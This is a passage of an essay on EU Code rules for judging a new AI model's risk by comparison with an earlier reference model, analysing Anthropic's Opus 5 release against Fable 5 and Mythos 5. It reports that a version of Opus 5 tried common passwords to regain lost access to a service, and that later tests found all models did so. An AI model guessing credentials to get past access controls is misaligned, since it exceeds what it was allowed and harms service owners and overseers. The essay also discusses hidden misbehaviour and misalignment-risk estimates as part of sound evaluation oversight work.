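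If both models score 100% on a test, their scores are equal however much the new model has improved, so a saturated test would automatically satisfy the condition on test scores. The Code calls for up-to-date tests to prevent this, but the influence-campaign test shows how quickly a test can become outdated. Small increases could also add up, because the conditions appear to let a model that qualified by comparison become the reference for the next, as long as it has completed the assessment process. Five releases that each gained a "negligible" two points would together gain ten. A developer can prevent this by always comparing new models with the last one that outsiders tested in full.

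### Opus 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic reasoned this way about Opus 5 in July 2026, though it didn't present the argument as an application of the EU rule. It argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, showed no more worrying signs of misalignment, and was not so good at hidden misbehaviour that the tests deserved less trust. It concluded that the risk of serious harm from the model's own misaligned actions was no higher than its estimate for Fable 5, which was "very low".

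Anthropic based its estimate of the risk from Opus 5 on the earlier evidence and used new tests to check that nothing had raised it. It ran its behavioural audit on Opus 5, monitored how staff used the model and tested its ability to carry out hidden tasks. This approach is reasonable when the models are similar, and the capability index supports the claim that they were. But the index is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for Opus 5.

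The argument was harder to make for biological weapons, where Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5. Anthropic skipped expert red-teaming and trials with human participants because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5. But Opus 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests and slightly better on some, such as a set of virology questions where it scored 0.59 to Mythos 5's 0.56.

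Anthropic based its judgement partly on a small practical trial, in which a model had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, and delivered 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. This is relevant evidence about long projects, but it comes from three runs. A later update or a better set-up could also remove the weakness, and with it the case for skipping the human tests. Anthropic did include tests run by people for Mythos 5.1, which had greater abilities.

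Differences in safeguards can make the comparison invalid even if the models are equally capable. Opus 5 had the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that it could search source code for vulnerabilities for any user. Anthropic allowed this because it helps programmers secure their code. But the evidence that Fable 5 was safe applied only with that use blocked, so Anthropic needed separate evidence that Opus 5 was safe with it allowed.

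The comparison can also fail because the estimate for the older model was wrong. In August, weeks after releasing Opus 5, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It had become less certain after incidents during cybersecurity tests, and in September it acknowledged that outside evaluators had found problems its internal tests had missed. Opus 5 could be as safe as Fable 5 and still be riskier than Anthropic had said in July. For such cases, the EU Code sets a deadline for developers to act when a model loses its status as a reference model.

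Two models can both go untested for the same failure, such as guessing login details. In July, Anthropic reported that an intermediate version of Opus 5 had once lost access to a service and tried common passwords to get back in. Anthropic didn't consider occasional actions like this a significant risk. It later built a test for this, and every model guessed in every run, which suggests that the behavior was much more general. Comparing Opus 5 with its predecessors could not have revealed this, because the predecessors probably did the same thing and nobody had yet tested them for it.
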